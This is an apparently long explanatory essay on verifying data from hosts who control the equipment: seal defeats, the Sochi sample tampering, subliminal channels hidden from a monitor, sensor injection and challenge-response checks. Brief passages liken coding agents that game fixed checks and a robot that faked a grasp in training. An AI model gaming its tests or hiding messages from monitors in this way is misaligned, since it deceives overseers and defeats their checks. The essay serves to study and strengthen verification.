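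When a host has that much time, the speed of an attack matters less than how closely someone will examine the seal afterwards. The Los Alamos team graded its defeats by the level of inspection they could pass. A type 1 defeat gets past the usual inspection, type 2 an unusually careful look at the outside, type 3 an examination of the opened seal, and type 4 the best forensic techniques available. By 2002 the team had demonstrated 289 defeats on 198 designs and classed about 15% of the defeats (roughly 43) as type 4. It had found no technique that would reveal those attacks, though it concedes that nobody can prove none exists.

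A cap seal opened in Vienna gets something like a type 3 examination. The 15% figure implies that at least some seals would fail even under that examination, but not that every seal would. Johnston complains that people who hear that seals can be defeated often conclude that seals are useless. He thinks a seal can detect tampering effectively if its users understand the likely attacks and look for them.

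The assessments found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of the attacks on the 244 seals, and feasible but harder ones for another 27%. Most of the simple ones changed how people fitted or inspected the seal rather than its design. Inspectors need samples of attacked seals and time to practise on them. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, report that users almost never make such changes. One reason is that a manager who hears a simple remedy exists may relax and never apply it.

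### Anti-evidence seals

A conventional seal has to preserve the evidence of an opening until someone inspects it, which gives the intruder time to repair the damage. Johnston's team proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which starts out holding a secret that indicates nobody has opened it and erases that secret when it detects an opening. Instead of hiding damage, the intruder then has to recreate information that no longer exists at the site. Similarly, an attacker who triggers the erasure in a secure coprocessor can't recover its key.

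The team's Time Trap, built from $8 of parts, has a light sensor and sits inside the container. Every minute it calculates a two-letter code from the time and a secret key, but doesn't display it. When light enters the container, the device erases the key within microseconds and permanently shows the time of opening and the code for that minute. An inspector who opens the container at 10.15 should see 10.15 and a code that headquarters, which has the key, can confirm. If someone had already opened it last month, the display would show the time of that opening instead. To cover this up, the intruder would need a device that shows the right code at whatever moment the inspector arrives.

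Each of the two letters comes from a set of 13, so a blind guess has a 1 in 169 (13 × 13) chance of being right, or 0.59%, and the intruder gets only one attempt. A computer could search all 65,535 possible keys almost instantly, but about 400 of them would produce the one code on the display, and the intruder could not tell which of those is correct.

Another prototype is for lorries. When the doors close, its handheld unit picks one of 135 company slogans, and at the destination the seal speaks that slogan if nobody has broken in. If somebody has, it speaks a different one, so the intruder can't tell that the seal detected the break-in. The slogans are public, and only the choice is secret. The design also exposes inspectors who skip the check. Headquarters need not tell them which slogan to expect, so they can report the right one only by going to the lorry and listening.

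These seals still depend on their sensors. If an intruder gets into the container without triggering the seal, the secret stays intact and the inspector receives a convincing all-clear. The Time Trap checks for attacks on its battery and sudden changes in temperature, and it can take up to 14 more sensors, but attackers can still try to defeat the sensors. A flat battery also looks the same as an intrusion. The team rated the Time Trap's security as high but called its ratings "only speculation", since none of the designs was finished. Its members had also warned that seals tend to show few vulnerabilities when their own proponents test them, and that caution applies to these ratings.

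### The Sochi sample bottles

The best-known defeat of a seal took place at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. An athlete's urine goes into two glass bottles, A and B, labeled with numbers instead of the athlete's name so that the anti-doping laboratory doesn't know whose it is. The laboratory opens the A bottle for testing and keeps the B bottle sealed in case the athlete asks for a second test. A toothed ring locks each cap, which is supposed to come off only if the laboratory breaks it.

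Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated for the World Anti-Doping Agency and published two reports in 2016. He relied partly on Grigory Rodchenkov, who had directed the laboratory and later fled to the United States. According to McLaren, Russia's security service, the FSB, had worked out before the Games how to remove the caps. Protected athletes photographed their paperwork and sent officials the numbers of their bottles. At night, laboratory staff passed those bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. FSB officers took them away and returned them open. Staff replaced the urine with clean urine that the athletes had provided months earlier, adjusted it to match the measurements on the paperwork, and put the original caps back on.

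The bottles kept their identity, because the glass, caps and numbers were genuine. Their integrity failed only partly. McLaren's forensic examiner found scratches inside caps that an untrained eye would miss, and some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce. In Johnston and Garcia's terms, the attack got past the usual inspection but not a forensic one, which nobody carried out for two years. The marks did not show who was responsible. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport annulled the sanctions on 28 Russian athletes because it found the evidence against each of them insufficient.

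Russia had an interest in the results and also ran the building where the bottles were stored overnight. Its officers had time to practise and could return a bottle before anybody missed it. A coding agent that trains against an unchanging check has a similar advantage, since every attempt is a chance to practise. A stronger bottle would have helped only until somebody learned to open it. The manufacturer brought out a new model, but in January 2018 the World Anti-Doping Agency investigated a report that people could open it by hand after freezing it, and the Winter Olympics the next month used an earlier model. Moving the bottles each evening to a store that Russian officials could not enter would have protected them without changing the cap.

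## Proving that data came unaltered from the sensor

A seal can keep people out of an instrument, but it can't protect the readings after they leave, usually over cables and networks that the host controls. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, faced this problem in the early 1970s. Sandia had designed seismic stations to check Soviet compliance with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. The Americans needed to know that nobody had replaced the record of an explosion with one showing no explosion, and the Soviets needed to know that the station sent only seismic data.

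Simmons explains in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that the usual military method met only the American need. The sender opened a sealed packet, added the secret code inside it to the message and encrypted both together. Without encryption, an enemy could have cut the code off a genuine message and attached it to a false one. But encryption would also have required the Soviets to let messages leave their territory without being able to read them.

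### Readable data with a secret tag

In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues left the data readable and attached a message authentication code, or tag. To compute the tag, equipment of this kind splits the data into blocks and encrypts the first. It then combines the result with the next block and encrypts again, repeating this through the last block. The final output is the tag. It depends on every bit of the data, so nobody can move it to a different record.

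The host could read the data but not the tag, so the monitor could have hidden a message in the tag. 64-bit tags sent every ten seconds could carry 69 kilobytes a day, or more than 11,000 words of text. The monitor therefore gave the host each key after the data had arrived, when it was too late for the host to forge data with it. The host then recomputed the tag, and a match showed that the monitor had not simply replaced the tag with a secret message. To cheat, the monitor would have had to find a key that turned the seismic data into the tag it wanted. Simmons points out that a host trying to forge data faces the same mathematical problem, so both sides relied on the strength of one cipher.

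This argument works for the whole tag but less well for a few bits of it. Equipment that could choose its keys freely would need only about 256 attempts to find one that set eight bits of the tag to chosen values. Generating the keys in a fixed sequence would largely remove that freedom. Simmons proposes such a sequence for a different reason, to let the monitor use a new key for each short block of data and release that key after about one round trip by satellite.

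### Forgery, replay, deletion and delay

Suppose a station sends a block of readable data every ten seconds. Each block contains the station's number, a message number and the time, and a 64-bit tag covers all of it. An explosion shakes the ground at 02:11:00, during block 41,206.

| Attack | What the host does | What the monitor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Writes a quiet block 41,206 and guesses the tag | The tag is wrong | The monitor rejects the block |
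| Replay | Sends block 39,000, from the previous evening, in its place | The tag is right, but the number and time are old | The monitor rejects the block |
| Deletion | Drops blocks 41,206 to 41,230 | The numbers jump from 41,205 to 41,231 | The monitor knows that 250 seconds are missing, but not what they contained |
| Delay | Holds the blocks for an hour | The time in each block is an hour old | The monitor gets true data late |

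Forgery and replay fail because the monitor never accepts the false record. Deletion and delay succeed, and the numbers and times only reveal them.

A guessed tag has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of being right. A host that made one guess a second would succeed about once in 585 billion years, but with a 16-bit tag it would succeed about every 18 hours. The key must also be long, because a host with one genuine block could now try every possible key for the standard American cipher of Simmons's time, which had a 56-bit key.

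Deletion is harder to deal with because equipment also loses data through ordinary faults. A station that is out of action 2% of the time loses about a week of data a year, so another four-minute gap is weak evidence of tampering. If the host cuts the link for good, no later message number arrives to reveal the gap, and the monitor has to notice that messages have stopped. *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12* (Baldwin, 2016) recommends regular messages confirming that the instrument is working. It also suggests keeping a copy of the data inside the sealed instrument so that the monitor can request a lost block again.

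Detecting delay requires a clock that the host cannot change. If the instrument gets the time from an outside source, Baldwin wants that signal signed as well. The message counter and clock must also keep their values through a power cut, since a host that could reset them might get old blocks accepted again. Very short delays will still be indistinguishable from ordinary network latency.

### Convincing a third party

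A monitor that shares the key with its sensor can verify that a record is genuine. This is enough if the monitor intends to respond alone, for example by leaving the treaty. Simmons gives the example of the United States, which resumed atmospheric tests in 1962 after the Soviet Union broke a moratorium in 1961. But a monitor that wants the United Nations to act has to convince others, and the host can reply that the monitor, which also holds the key, made the record up.

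Digital signatures solve only part of this problem. In Simmons's next design, the Americans would put a private signing key in the borehole with the seismometer, in a package that destroyed the key if anyone tampered with it. The Soviets would get the public key in advance, so they could check each message before it left, holding it briefly in a buffer if necessary, without waiting for a key. But the Americans could still sign a forgery, because they had installed the private key.

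Simmons chose to chain several authentication channels together. The monitor, the host and an arbiter each put a signing unit that they built themselves in the borehole, with a private key that only its owner knows. The first unit signs the data, the next signs the first unit's output, and so on. Everyone has all the public keys and can remove and check each layer. The parties can use different algorithms. Simmons had also considered combining secrets from all the parties into one key that none of them knew, but somebody would have had to build the device that held it, and the others would have had to trust that device.

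To forge a message, someone needs every private key. The monitor lacks the host's key, so the host can't plausibly accuse it of forgery. With only two units, the host could make that accusation plausible by publishing its own key, because the monitor would then hold both. The arbiter's unit prevents this by adding a third key that the monitor lacks.

If the host and the arbiter conspire, the monitor can still tell whether a message is genuine by checking its own layer, but it may be unable to convince anyone else. Simmons notes that this is the worst outcome for the monitor, and that the earlier design left it in that position from the start. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* generalises the result to two or more parties. Each has to trust only the part it contributed, and no group that leaves out even one party can forge a message undetected.

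### Messages hidden in the signature

A host that can read and verify everything a station sends may still miss a message hidden in the signature. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, calls this a subliminal channel, and says he first conceived of it as a way to cheat in treaty verification.

His simplest version uses a cipher with two secret encryption keys instead of the one the host knows about. Both produce messages that the public key decrypts to the same seismic data. The sender uses one key to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The host decrypts the message, finds the data it expected and lets it through. In this version the hidden bits weaken security, so a 64-bit authenticator that carries 32 hidden bits protects against forgery only as well as a 32-bit one.

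Some signature schemes have spare room, so hiding a message costs no security against outsiders. The scheme published by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal uses a new random number r for every signature. The signer publishes a prime p, a base w and the public key k = wᵘ mod p, where u is the private key and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The signature on a message m consists of two numbers, x and y:

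x = wʳ mod p

m = ux + ry mod (p − 1), which the signer solves for y.

Anyone can check that wᵐ and kˣxʸ leave the same remainder when divided by p. Simmons replaces the random r with a secret message. A receiver who knows u can recover the secret message from the second equation.

For example, let p = 23, w = 5 and u = 7, which gives k = 17. The open message is 10 and the hidden one is 9. The signer computes x = 5⁹ mod 23 = 11 and then y = 17. The host checks the signature and gets 9 on both sides, so it is valid. (This 9 matches the hidden message only by coincidence.) The receiver calculates 10 − 7 × 11, which is 21 mod 22, and then finds that 17 must be multiplied by 9 to give 21 mod 22. A real prime has hundreds of digits, and the host can't tell a hidden message that looks random from a random number.

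The receiver needs the private key to read the hidden message, so it can also forge signatures. A monitor that installed the key in its own station already has that key. Chaining doesn't remove the hidden message, because the monitor's signature must come out of the other parties' layers unchanged, including anything hidden in it.

Simmons (1998), *The history of subliminal channels*, traces the discovery to a 1978 plan for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a US field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Signed messages would have reported the count. The first subliminal channels could carry only a couple of bits, but ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so a handful of messages could have revealed a missile's location. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) notes that Simmons attributed the plan's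 abandonment to its cost, not to this flaw. The post includes a request to readers for another source, so the story's details rest largely on his account.

Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, proposes that the host take part in the exchange instead of only reading it. The sender proves that a message is genuine by answering the receiver's random questions. The host mixes its own random numbers into the questions and answers as they pass. This destroys anything hidden there but leaves the proof valid. The sender can still signal one bit by making the exchange fail, but the host will notice. Desmedt's version for ordinary signatures is less practical. He also warns that a station can hide information in the timing or modulation of its transmissions, which needs separate countermeasures.

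### Signing inside the camera

The IAEA's surveillance cameras sign pictures as early in the channel as they can. According to *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, by Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, the signing electronics are close to the image sensor, inside the same tamper-indicating enclosure. The host therefore has no exposed cable where it could alter a picture before it is signed.

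In the design that Sandia National Laboratories presented in 2012, the camera signs each picture with the Digital Signature Algorithm and then encrypts it. Because the signature applies to the unencrypted picture, an inspector can still check it after decrypting the file. A second layer of encryption and authentication, the kind that protects web traffic, covers the link to the recording equipment. A master key encrypts the private keys stored in the camera. Changing the camera's settings requires both a certificate approved by the inspectorate and a password.

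The system also makes pictures harder to delete. The camera keeps them on its own memory card, an interface unit keeps a second copy, and a pair of mirrored drives in the recording cabinet holds more copies. Each has backup power.

The host in Simmons's scheme insisted on reading everything that left its territory, but a host to the IAEA has to let encrypted pictures out. A subliminal channel would matter little here, because the host already can't read the pictures, and a few bits hidden in the signature would add almost nothing to what they can carry. The inspectorate also wants the data kept secret because an operator who sees it knows when a device has stopped working.

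### Who holds the keys

Remotely monitored seals depend heavily on proper key handling. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes four generations of a battery-powered seal from Sandia. Each has a fibre-optic loop and sends a message to the inspectorate if someone breaks the loop.

The first generation of seals used shared keys. Staff loaded two into each seal by hand, one for authentication and one for encryption, and entered copies into the system at headquarters. A thousand seals would need 2,000 keys, all of which existed outside the seals at some point. A thief who obtained both keys for a seal could forge its messages. Sandia accepted this risk because public-key calculations would have drained a battery meant to last several years. Simpler electronics were also easier to inspect for hidden features.

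In the second generation, each seal generates its own private key, never reveals it and destroys it if it detects tampering. The seal then switches to a default key, so the inspectorate can tell that something is wrong. But the seal sends its public key to headquarters over the operator's network. An operator could intercept that key, substitute its own, and then alter and re-sign every message, and the signatures would still pass verification. Encryption makes this attack much harder, but staff load the encryption key by hand, and somebody could steal it.

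The third generation adds a signing authority, a device that the inspectorate controls. Before the seal leaves for the facility, the authority signs the seal's public key. Headquarters already has the authority's public key, so it can recognise a substitute. The same arrangement lets a seal check that a command comes from headquarters.

The fourth generation, which Sandia planned to have in all its monitoring devices by the end of 2016, replaces the permanent encryption keys. The seal and headquarters each create half of a new key and send it encrypted with a temporary key pair, which they then discard. An attacker who records the traffic and later extracts the seal's permanent private key still can't decrypt the recording. The inspectorate can also change the encryption key once it has confirmed an operator's declaration, then give the operator the old key so the operator can read the earlier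 data. Simmons used a similar delayed release of keys in 1972.

After these changes, the inspectorate must closely guard one key pair instead of thousands of secrets. However, anyone who stole the authority's private key could certify a counterfeit seal as genuine.

### Signatures in the test-ban network

Simmons's stations were forerunners of the network that now operates worldwide under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. According to *Seismology and CTBT Verification*, the treaty's protocol lists 50 seismic sites that send data continuously by satellite to the International Data Centre. A state could delete its own station's record of an explosion, but not the records from stations in other countries that detected it.

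*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* considers applying authentication at different points in this network, or not at all, and recommends it at every critical station. The paper proposes a design and doesn't establish how any particular station works. The choice of point matters because an intruder could log in to a seismic instrument and change its time or station name, as in the attack mentioned earlier. The signature check will fail if the data is altered after signing, but if the change is made inside the instrument before then, the instrument will sign the false information.

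### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature shows only that something holding the private key signed exactly these bytes, so the monitor needs other evidence for any further conclusion.

The monitor can conclude that the data came from the sensor only if the signing key never left the sensor. A breached enclosure therefore casts doubt even on data with valid signatures. A valid signature also can't prove that the device's builder was honest, or that the camera recorded the real scene instead of a photograph held in front of the lens.

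A signature also can't show whether data was altered before signing. *Spent Fuel NDA Project* (Baldwin, 2014) examines instruments meant to check used reactor fuel before burial. Their detectors sit under water and send unsigned pulses up a cable to electronics beside the pool, so they are vulnerable to the signal-generator attack described earlier. "Digitally-signed garbage is still garbage," Baldwin writes. Moving the digitizer under water would help, but it would expose more complicated electronics to radiation.

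Even a fully enclosed instrument can't establish which fuel assembly it is measuring, whether the assembly is in the right position, or whether someone has added a neutron absorber to the water. Some of the instruments also irradiate the fuel with neutrons from a separate californium source. If the operator swapped that source for one of a different strength, unaltered data would lead to the wrong conclusion. Baldwin therefore recommends separate instruments to identify the assembly and confirm its position, each signing its own messages. He would also measure the neutron source without fuel present, which could expose a substitute of the wrong strength.

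## Detecting a false scene in front of a true sensor

If someone holds a photograph of a storeroom in front of a camera, the camera will sign the resulting image just as it would sign an image of the real storeroom. Every other kind of sensor has the same weakness. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, point out that nobody can authenticate the physical measurement or the analog signal on its way to the digitizer.

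A host can deceive a working sensor in two ways. In a staged scene, the host changes what there is to measure, for example by holding a flame under a thermometer, and the sensor accurately measures the altered scene. A later section describes a robot that staged a scene during training by placing its hand so that it only appeared to grasp an object. In out-of-band injection, the host leaves the scene alone and sends sound, light or radio waves that the sensor was never meant to measure, which make it report something that isn't there. For example, a microphone can register ultrasound as speech, whereas playing actual speech to it would be staging. A filter may remove the ultrasound, but no filter can remove a photograph of a storeroom held in front of a camera, because the photograph reflects the same visible light as a real storeroom.

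### How injection works

A sensor starts with a transducer, a part that turns light, pressure or movement into a voltage. Amplifiers and filters strengthen and clean the voltage, and a converter measures it at regular intervals. Each of these parts responds to more than its designers intended. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of attacks that exploit these unintended responses, divides the signals that cause them into two types. An out-of-range signal is the kind of energy the sensor is meant to measure, but at the wrong strength or frequency, like ultrasound reaching a microphone. A cross-field signal is a different kind of energy. For instance, a flickering laser can slightly heat a microphone's diaphragm, which makes it move and produces a voltage, so the microphone records sound in a silent room.

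| Mechanism | What happens inside the sensor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | A signal beyond the sensor's range holds the output at its maximum | A strong laser blinds a camera |
| Nonlinearity | An amplifier mixes two frequencies and produces new ones | Ultrasound becomes an audible command |
| Aliasing | The converter samples too slowly and records a fast signal as a slow one | A rapid vibration looks like a gradual movement |
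| Resonance | Sound at the right pitch shakes a tiny moving part | A motionless gyroscope reports a turn |
| Antenna effect | A wire picks up radio waves as a voltage | A heart implant registers a false heartbeat |

If an amplifier's output contains a small amount of its input squared, two ultrasonic tones at 40,000 and 41,000 cycles a second produce a third at the difference, 1,000 cycles a second, which people can hear. Aliasing can also produce a low frequency that was not in the input. If a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second, a vibration of 1,001 cycles a second completes one cycle and a thousandth of another between readings, so the readings trace a slow wave of one cycle a second. Software that receives only the readings cannot distinguish this wave from a real slow movement.

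Xiao and colleagues also rate how practical the published attacks are. Ultrasound attacks on microphones have worked from about 20 metres away and laser attacks from up to 25 metres, often with equipment costing less than $1,000. Radio-wave attacks often worked only within 10 centimetres and usually needed bulky equipment costing more than $5,000. These limits matter less when the attacker is the host, who can leave a transmitter against the sensor's enclosure. An interfering signal sent along the host's power cable can also travel more than 10 metres. A second sensor on the same supply gives no protection, because the signal reaches both.

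The review finds that none of the usual features of a larger system fully protects it against false sensor readings. A control system that constantly corrects itself can ignore rapid noise, but a false reading may make it overcorrect, so that a camera stabilizer starts to shake the camera. Systems that combine several sensors often rely mainly on whichever seems most certain at the time. In one self-driving design, the laser scanner and motion sensors gave uncertain readings, so the system relied mainly on satellite positioning, and a false position signal then determined the combined result. Image-recognition software is harder to mislead with a crude signal, but attackers can search for a signal that exploits its particular weaknesses.

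### Shielding, filters and dummy sensors

Shielding blocks unwanted energy before it reaches the sensor. According to Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, it is cheap and works well against sound and infrared light, but a strong enough magnetic field will get through a shield of any thickness. A shield also can't cover the opening through which the sensor takes its measurement. A filter can remove frequencies that the sensor doesn't need if it comes before the amplifier or converter that would make them look like ordinary signals, but it can't remove a false signal within the sensor's normal frequency range.

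A dummy sensor has the same weaknesses as the real one but does not respond to the quantity being measured. A microphone sealed against sound, for example, would still pick up radio interference. The dummy should read nothing, so any reading is a sign of injection. Some designs also subtract the dummy's reading from the real sensor's to recover the true signal. Barua and Al Faruque note that this fails once the real sensor is saturated, because its output no longer contains the true signal. The two sensors also sit slightly apart, so they may receive the interference at different strengths.

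None of these defences detects a staged scene. For example, a dummy camera with a covered lens produces a black image whether the camera next to it is pointed at the storeroom or at a photograph of it.

### Recognising the individual sensor

Johnson (1987), in *A Video Authentication Technique*, warned that someone could insert a memory device into a surveillance camera's cable and freeze the picture indefinitely. Signing pictures inside the camera prevents this, but radiation would damage digital electronics in some places, such as a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. These places still need a separate analog camera, which sends an unsigned picture out to equipment that digitizes it.

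IAEA staff have tried using sensor noise to authenticate pictures. Every image sensor adds a faint noise pattern that is unique to it, so an inspector can compare the pattern in a new picture with a reference from the same camera. Simlinger, Rocchi and Hadfi (2014) report promising but preliminary tests of this method in *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data*. However, a host who obtains enough pictures might estimate the pattern and add it to a forgery. The team was also testing a chip that could replace expensive tamper-indicating conduit by detecting changes in the camera's wiring.

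*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a fingerprint that is harder to copy. The inspector makes a neutron detector from an optically complex material, shines a laser into it from random positions and angles, and keeps a private list of the resulting light patterns. To substitute another detector, someone would have to reproduce patterns without knowing which ones the inspector will check.

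A fingerprint identifies the sensor that took a reading. If someone puts a photograph in front of the lens, the resulting image still passes this test, because the genuine camera took it.

### Lighting the scene

The monitor can check the scene by changing it unpredictably and seeing whether the change appears in the data. A clock in view of the camera shows that time is passing, but the clock's owner can set it to any time. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories therefore proposed that the inspector control a light, a method Baldwin and colleagues call dynamic optical watermarking. A lamp packaged with the camera projects spots onto the scene, and the inspector's equipment randomly varies their colour, brightness, position and timing. Software compares pictures taken with and without the light, so it can detect spots too faint for a person to notice.

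The idea was developed for hot cells, where mirrors would relay the picture through a pipe to a camera outside the shielding. The pipe gives the host another place to insert a false image. In *Standoff Video Surveillance for High Radiation Applications*, Baldwin, Sweatt and Thomas distinguish two ways for the inspector to use the light. If the inspector adds it to the picture at the far end of the pipe, seeing it at the camera shows that nobody has substituted an image in the pipe. This only restores the assurance that an ordinary signing camera gives. If the inspector shines the light on the scene, it can also help reveal a photograph placed in front of the mirrors.

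In a laboratory test, a camera with a two-metre optical path viewed a toolbox lit by coloured LEDs. The camera could pick up a blue spot on the box even in a bright room. At the time of the report, the researchers had not yet automated spot detection, synchronised the lights with the camera or varied the number and position of the spots. They also did not test whether a response could be forged.

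A photograph also reflects coloured light, so a blue spot is weak evidence that the scene is real. The spot's shape, size and position are more useful because they depend on how far away each surface is. Light that would bend across a real drum and throw the drum's shadow on the wall behind it will look different on flat paper. Baldwin and colleagues suggest using shadows and reflective surfaces to complicate how the scene responds to the light. A host with a screen in front of the lens could still detect the spot and draw the expected shadow, if there is time to do both before the camera takes the picture.

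### What guessing costs the forger

Suppose each challenge has two equally likely answers, such as light on or light off, and the forger can't see which one the monitor has chosen. The chance of guessing k independent challenges correctly is

P = (1/2)ᵏ = 2⁻ᵏ.

For 20 challenges this is 1 in 1,048,576, or about one in a million. Ten more would make it about one in a billion.

This calculation assumes that the forger has to guess. If the forger can observe each challenge and produce the right answer in time, P is 1 for any number of challenges. Even a forger who sees and answers only 90% of the challenges and guesses the rest gets each one right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the chance of passing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The monitor must send a physical challenge into a place the host controls, so the host can usually observe it. The method's security therefore depends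 mainly on how long the host needs to respond.

### Switching an active sensor off

An active sensor sends out energy and measures what comes back, as radar does. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, describe PyCRA, which uses this property to detect false signals. One of their examples is the wheel-speed sensor in a car's anti-lock brakes, which produces a magnetic field and measures how the teeth of a rotating metal ring disturb it. A false speed can make the car skid. PyCRA switches the field off for a few milliseconds at random moments. The ring has no field of its own, so anything the sensor still measures must come from another source.

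A forger can detect when the sensor goes silent and switch off too, but electrical hardware takes time to fall silent. In PyCRA's worked example, the forger's signal takes 2 milliseconds to disappear, while the sensor's own signal takes 15 times as long and could hide the forgery. PyCRA therefore predicts with a mathematical model how the sensor's signal should fade, and raises an alarm if the measured signal differs too much.

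The forger also has to notice when the silence ends. PyCRA can make this harder by first restoring the field at reduced strength, so that background noise obscures the change. Halving the strength makes the forger take four times as long to detect the change with the same reliability. Repetition helps as well. If the forger has a probability α of making a detectable mistake in each challenge, K challenges expose the attack with a probability of at least

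1 − (1 − α)ᴷ.

A forger who slips up only 1% of the time has a 99.3% chance of being caught within 500 challenges.

A faster forger can avoid these mistakes. *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed how to bypass PyCRA, and Barua and Al Faruque report that a low-cost circuit was enough. A digital sensor measures only at intervals, so the forger has time to stop before the next measurement. If the sensor takes its first measurement 5 milliseconds after switching off its own signal, a forged signal that fades in 2 milliseconds is already gone.

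PyCRA also assumes that the attacker can't touch the sensor and that the object it measures is genuine. A host could replace the object, so the scheme guards against injection but not staging. It doesn't work for passive sensors, such as thermometers and ordinary cameras, because they have nothing to switch off. Sandia's lamp in effect turns a passive camera into an active sensor.

### A sealed room with twenty mirrors

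A host that stores nuclear warheads may refuse to allow cameras or regular visits. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (2023), Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues tested a way to check remotely that nobody has disturbed such a store. They used a steel container 6 metres long, 2.2 metres wide and 2.1 metres high. It held empty steel drums and two antennas surrounded by 20 small motorised aluminium mirrors. Radio waves from one antenna bounced off the mirrors, walls and drums before reaching the other.

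A challenge is one setting of all 20 mirrors. The response is a list of 100 numbers that give the strength of the received signal at frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz. Setting the mirrors and taking the measurement takes about 0.4 seconds. The procedure has four steps:

1. The inspector visits once, installs the equipment and seals the room.
2. The inspector records the responses to a secret list of random mirror settings, then leaves.
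3. From a distance, the inspector sends a setting from the list, and the host must return the response within a short time.
4. The inspector accepts a response close enough to the recorded one and deletes that setting from the list.

The gap between challenges should be short, perhaps a minute, so that the host has little time to move anything. The inspector can fill the gaps with random settings whose responses nobody has recorded, because the host can't tell them from the real challenges. The equipment needs no secret key or tamper-resistant housing, because the evidence comes from the difficulty of producing the right response without the undisturbed room.

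Over four weeks, responses to the same setting varied far less than responses to different settings. Moving one drum by about a millimetre changed the response by more than the normal variation, and moving it 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it.

Recording every response in advance would take the host some 15 billion years. Each mirror has 200 positions, but small turns make little difference, so Tobisch and colleagues count only eight useful positions per mirror. That still leaves 8²⁰ settings, about 10¹⁸, and each takes 0.4 seconds to measure. Building an exact copy of the room would also be hard, especially if the inspector adds objects such as balls of crumpled foil. A full simulation would have to solve for about a trillion unknowns within seconds, roughly a thousand times more than the largest supercomputer simulations at the time.

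Machine learning is the more serious threat. The researchers trained neural networks on up to 1.28 million examples to predict responses from mirror settings. With 16 to 20 mirrors and about a million examples, the predictions were not good enough to pass, but the errors shrank steadily as the number of examples grew. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimate that defeating 16 mirrors would take about 3 million examples, or roughly two weeks of continuous measurement, and defeating 20 would take about 11 million, or roughly eight weeks.

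Eight weeks of protection is too short for a store that inspectors visit once a year. The host has the equipment on its premises, so it could run it between challenges to collect data, train a model, remove the drums and use the model to forge responses. More mirrors would help, but the number of examples a forger needs grows much more slowly than the number of possible settings. Extending the two estimates suggests that about 28 mirrors would last a year, though two extrapolated points are weak evidence on which to base a treaty. A learning method that needed a tenth of the data would cut the eight weeks to less than six days. The researchers' threshold favours the attacker, because the system counts as broken once the average prediction error is low enough. A forger who must pass every time would need more accurate predictions.

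The experiment also leaves practical questions open. It took place indoors with empty drums, whereas an operating store might need maintenance that moves something. Even a legitimate change would make the secret list useless and require the inspector to visit again. The inspector must also record the list inside the host's own building without the host learning it.

### When the forger can model the scene

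Shielding, filters and dummy sensors don't depend on the forger being slow, but they don't protect against staging. The active methods all need a physical response that the forger can't imitate before the deadline. PyCRA uses the time hardware takes to stop emitting a signal, Sandia's lamp uses the way light falls on a three-dimensional scene, and the container uses the path of radio waves through a cluttered room. Once the forger has a fast and accurate model of that response, sending more challenges of the same kind achieves little.

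When a developer tests a coding agent's program on fresh, randomly chosen inputs, the program can also observe the challenges it receives. But a program that gives the correct output for any such input is close to the working software the developer wanted, unless it copies the answers from somewhere on the machine. A model of the container is of no value to the inspector, because it can still produce correct responses after the drums are gone.

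The monitor then has to limit what the forger can learn or where the forgery can be placed. New objects in the room would make the forger's old model of it inaccurate, but someone has to bring them in and record new responses. Baldwin and colleagues suggest placing several cameras so that each can see another. A host would then have to keep several false scenes consistent and hide the screens from every camera. If the host can do that too, the inspector has to return and check the room in person.

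## Accepting an instrument that the other side has handled

An inspector who checks an object in person usually needs an instrument, and the host will want to examine that instrument first. The conflict is sharpest when the object may be a nuclear warhead. Past treaties between the United States and Russia mostly counted missiles and bombers. A treaty that required the two countries to dismantle warheads would need a way to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead, because a host could hand over a fake and keep the plutonium.

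A warhead gives off gamma rays and neutrons that could help an inspector determine whether it is real. But the same radiation can reveal the amount and arrangement of its nuclear material, which nuclear-armed states keep secret. The host suspects that the inspector's instrument records the design, and the inspector suspects that the host has hidden a switch in the instrument that lets a fake warhead pass.

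### Information barriers

An information barrier takes the secret measurement, analyses it inside a closed unit and displays only a simple result, such as pass or fail. MacArthur and colleagues point out that keeping the secrets from the inspector also hides the data needed to check the result. A green light could therefore mean that the object is a warhead, or that someone has wired the light to the power supply.

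The barrier can make an attribute measurement or a template measurement. An attribute measurement checks agreed properties against thresholds, for example whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. The parties have to negotiate the thresholds, and any object that meets them will pass. A template measurement compares the object with a recording of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. According to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019), a template measurement can take a few minutes with a simple detector, while an attribute measurement may take hours. But the template is secret, so the parties must store it where the inspector can't read it and the host can't change it.

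The template in Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System consists of only 16 numbers, each a count of gamma rays in one energy range.

### Why both sides want the last look

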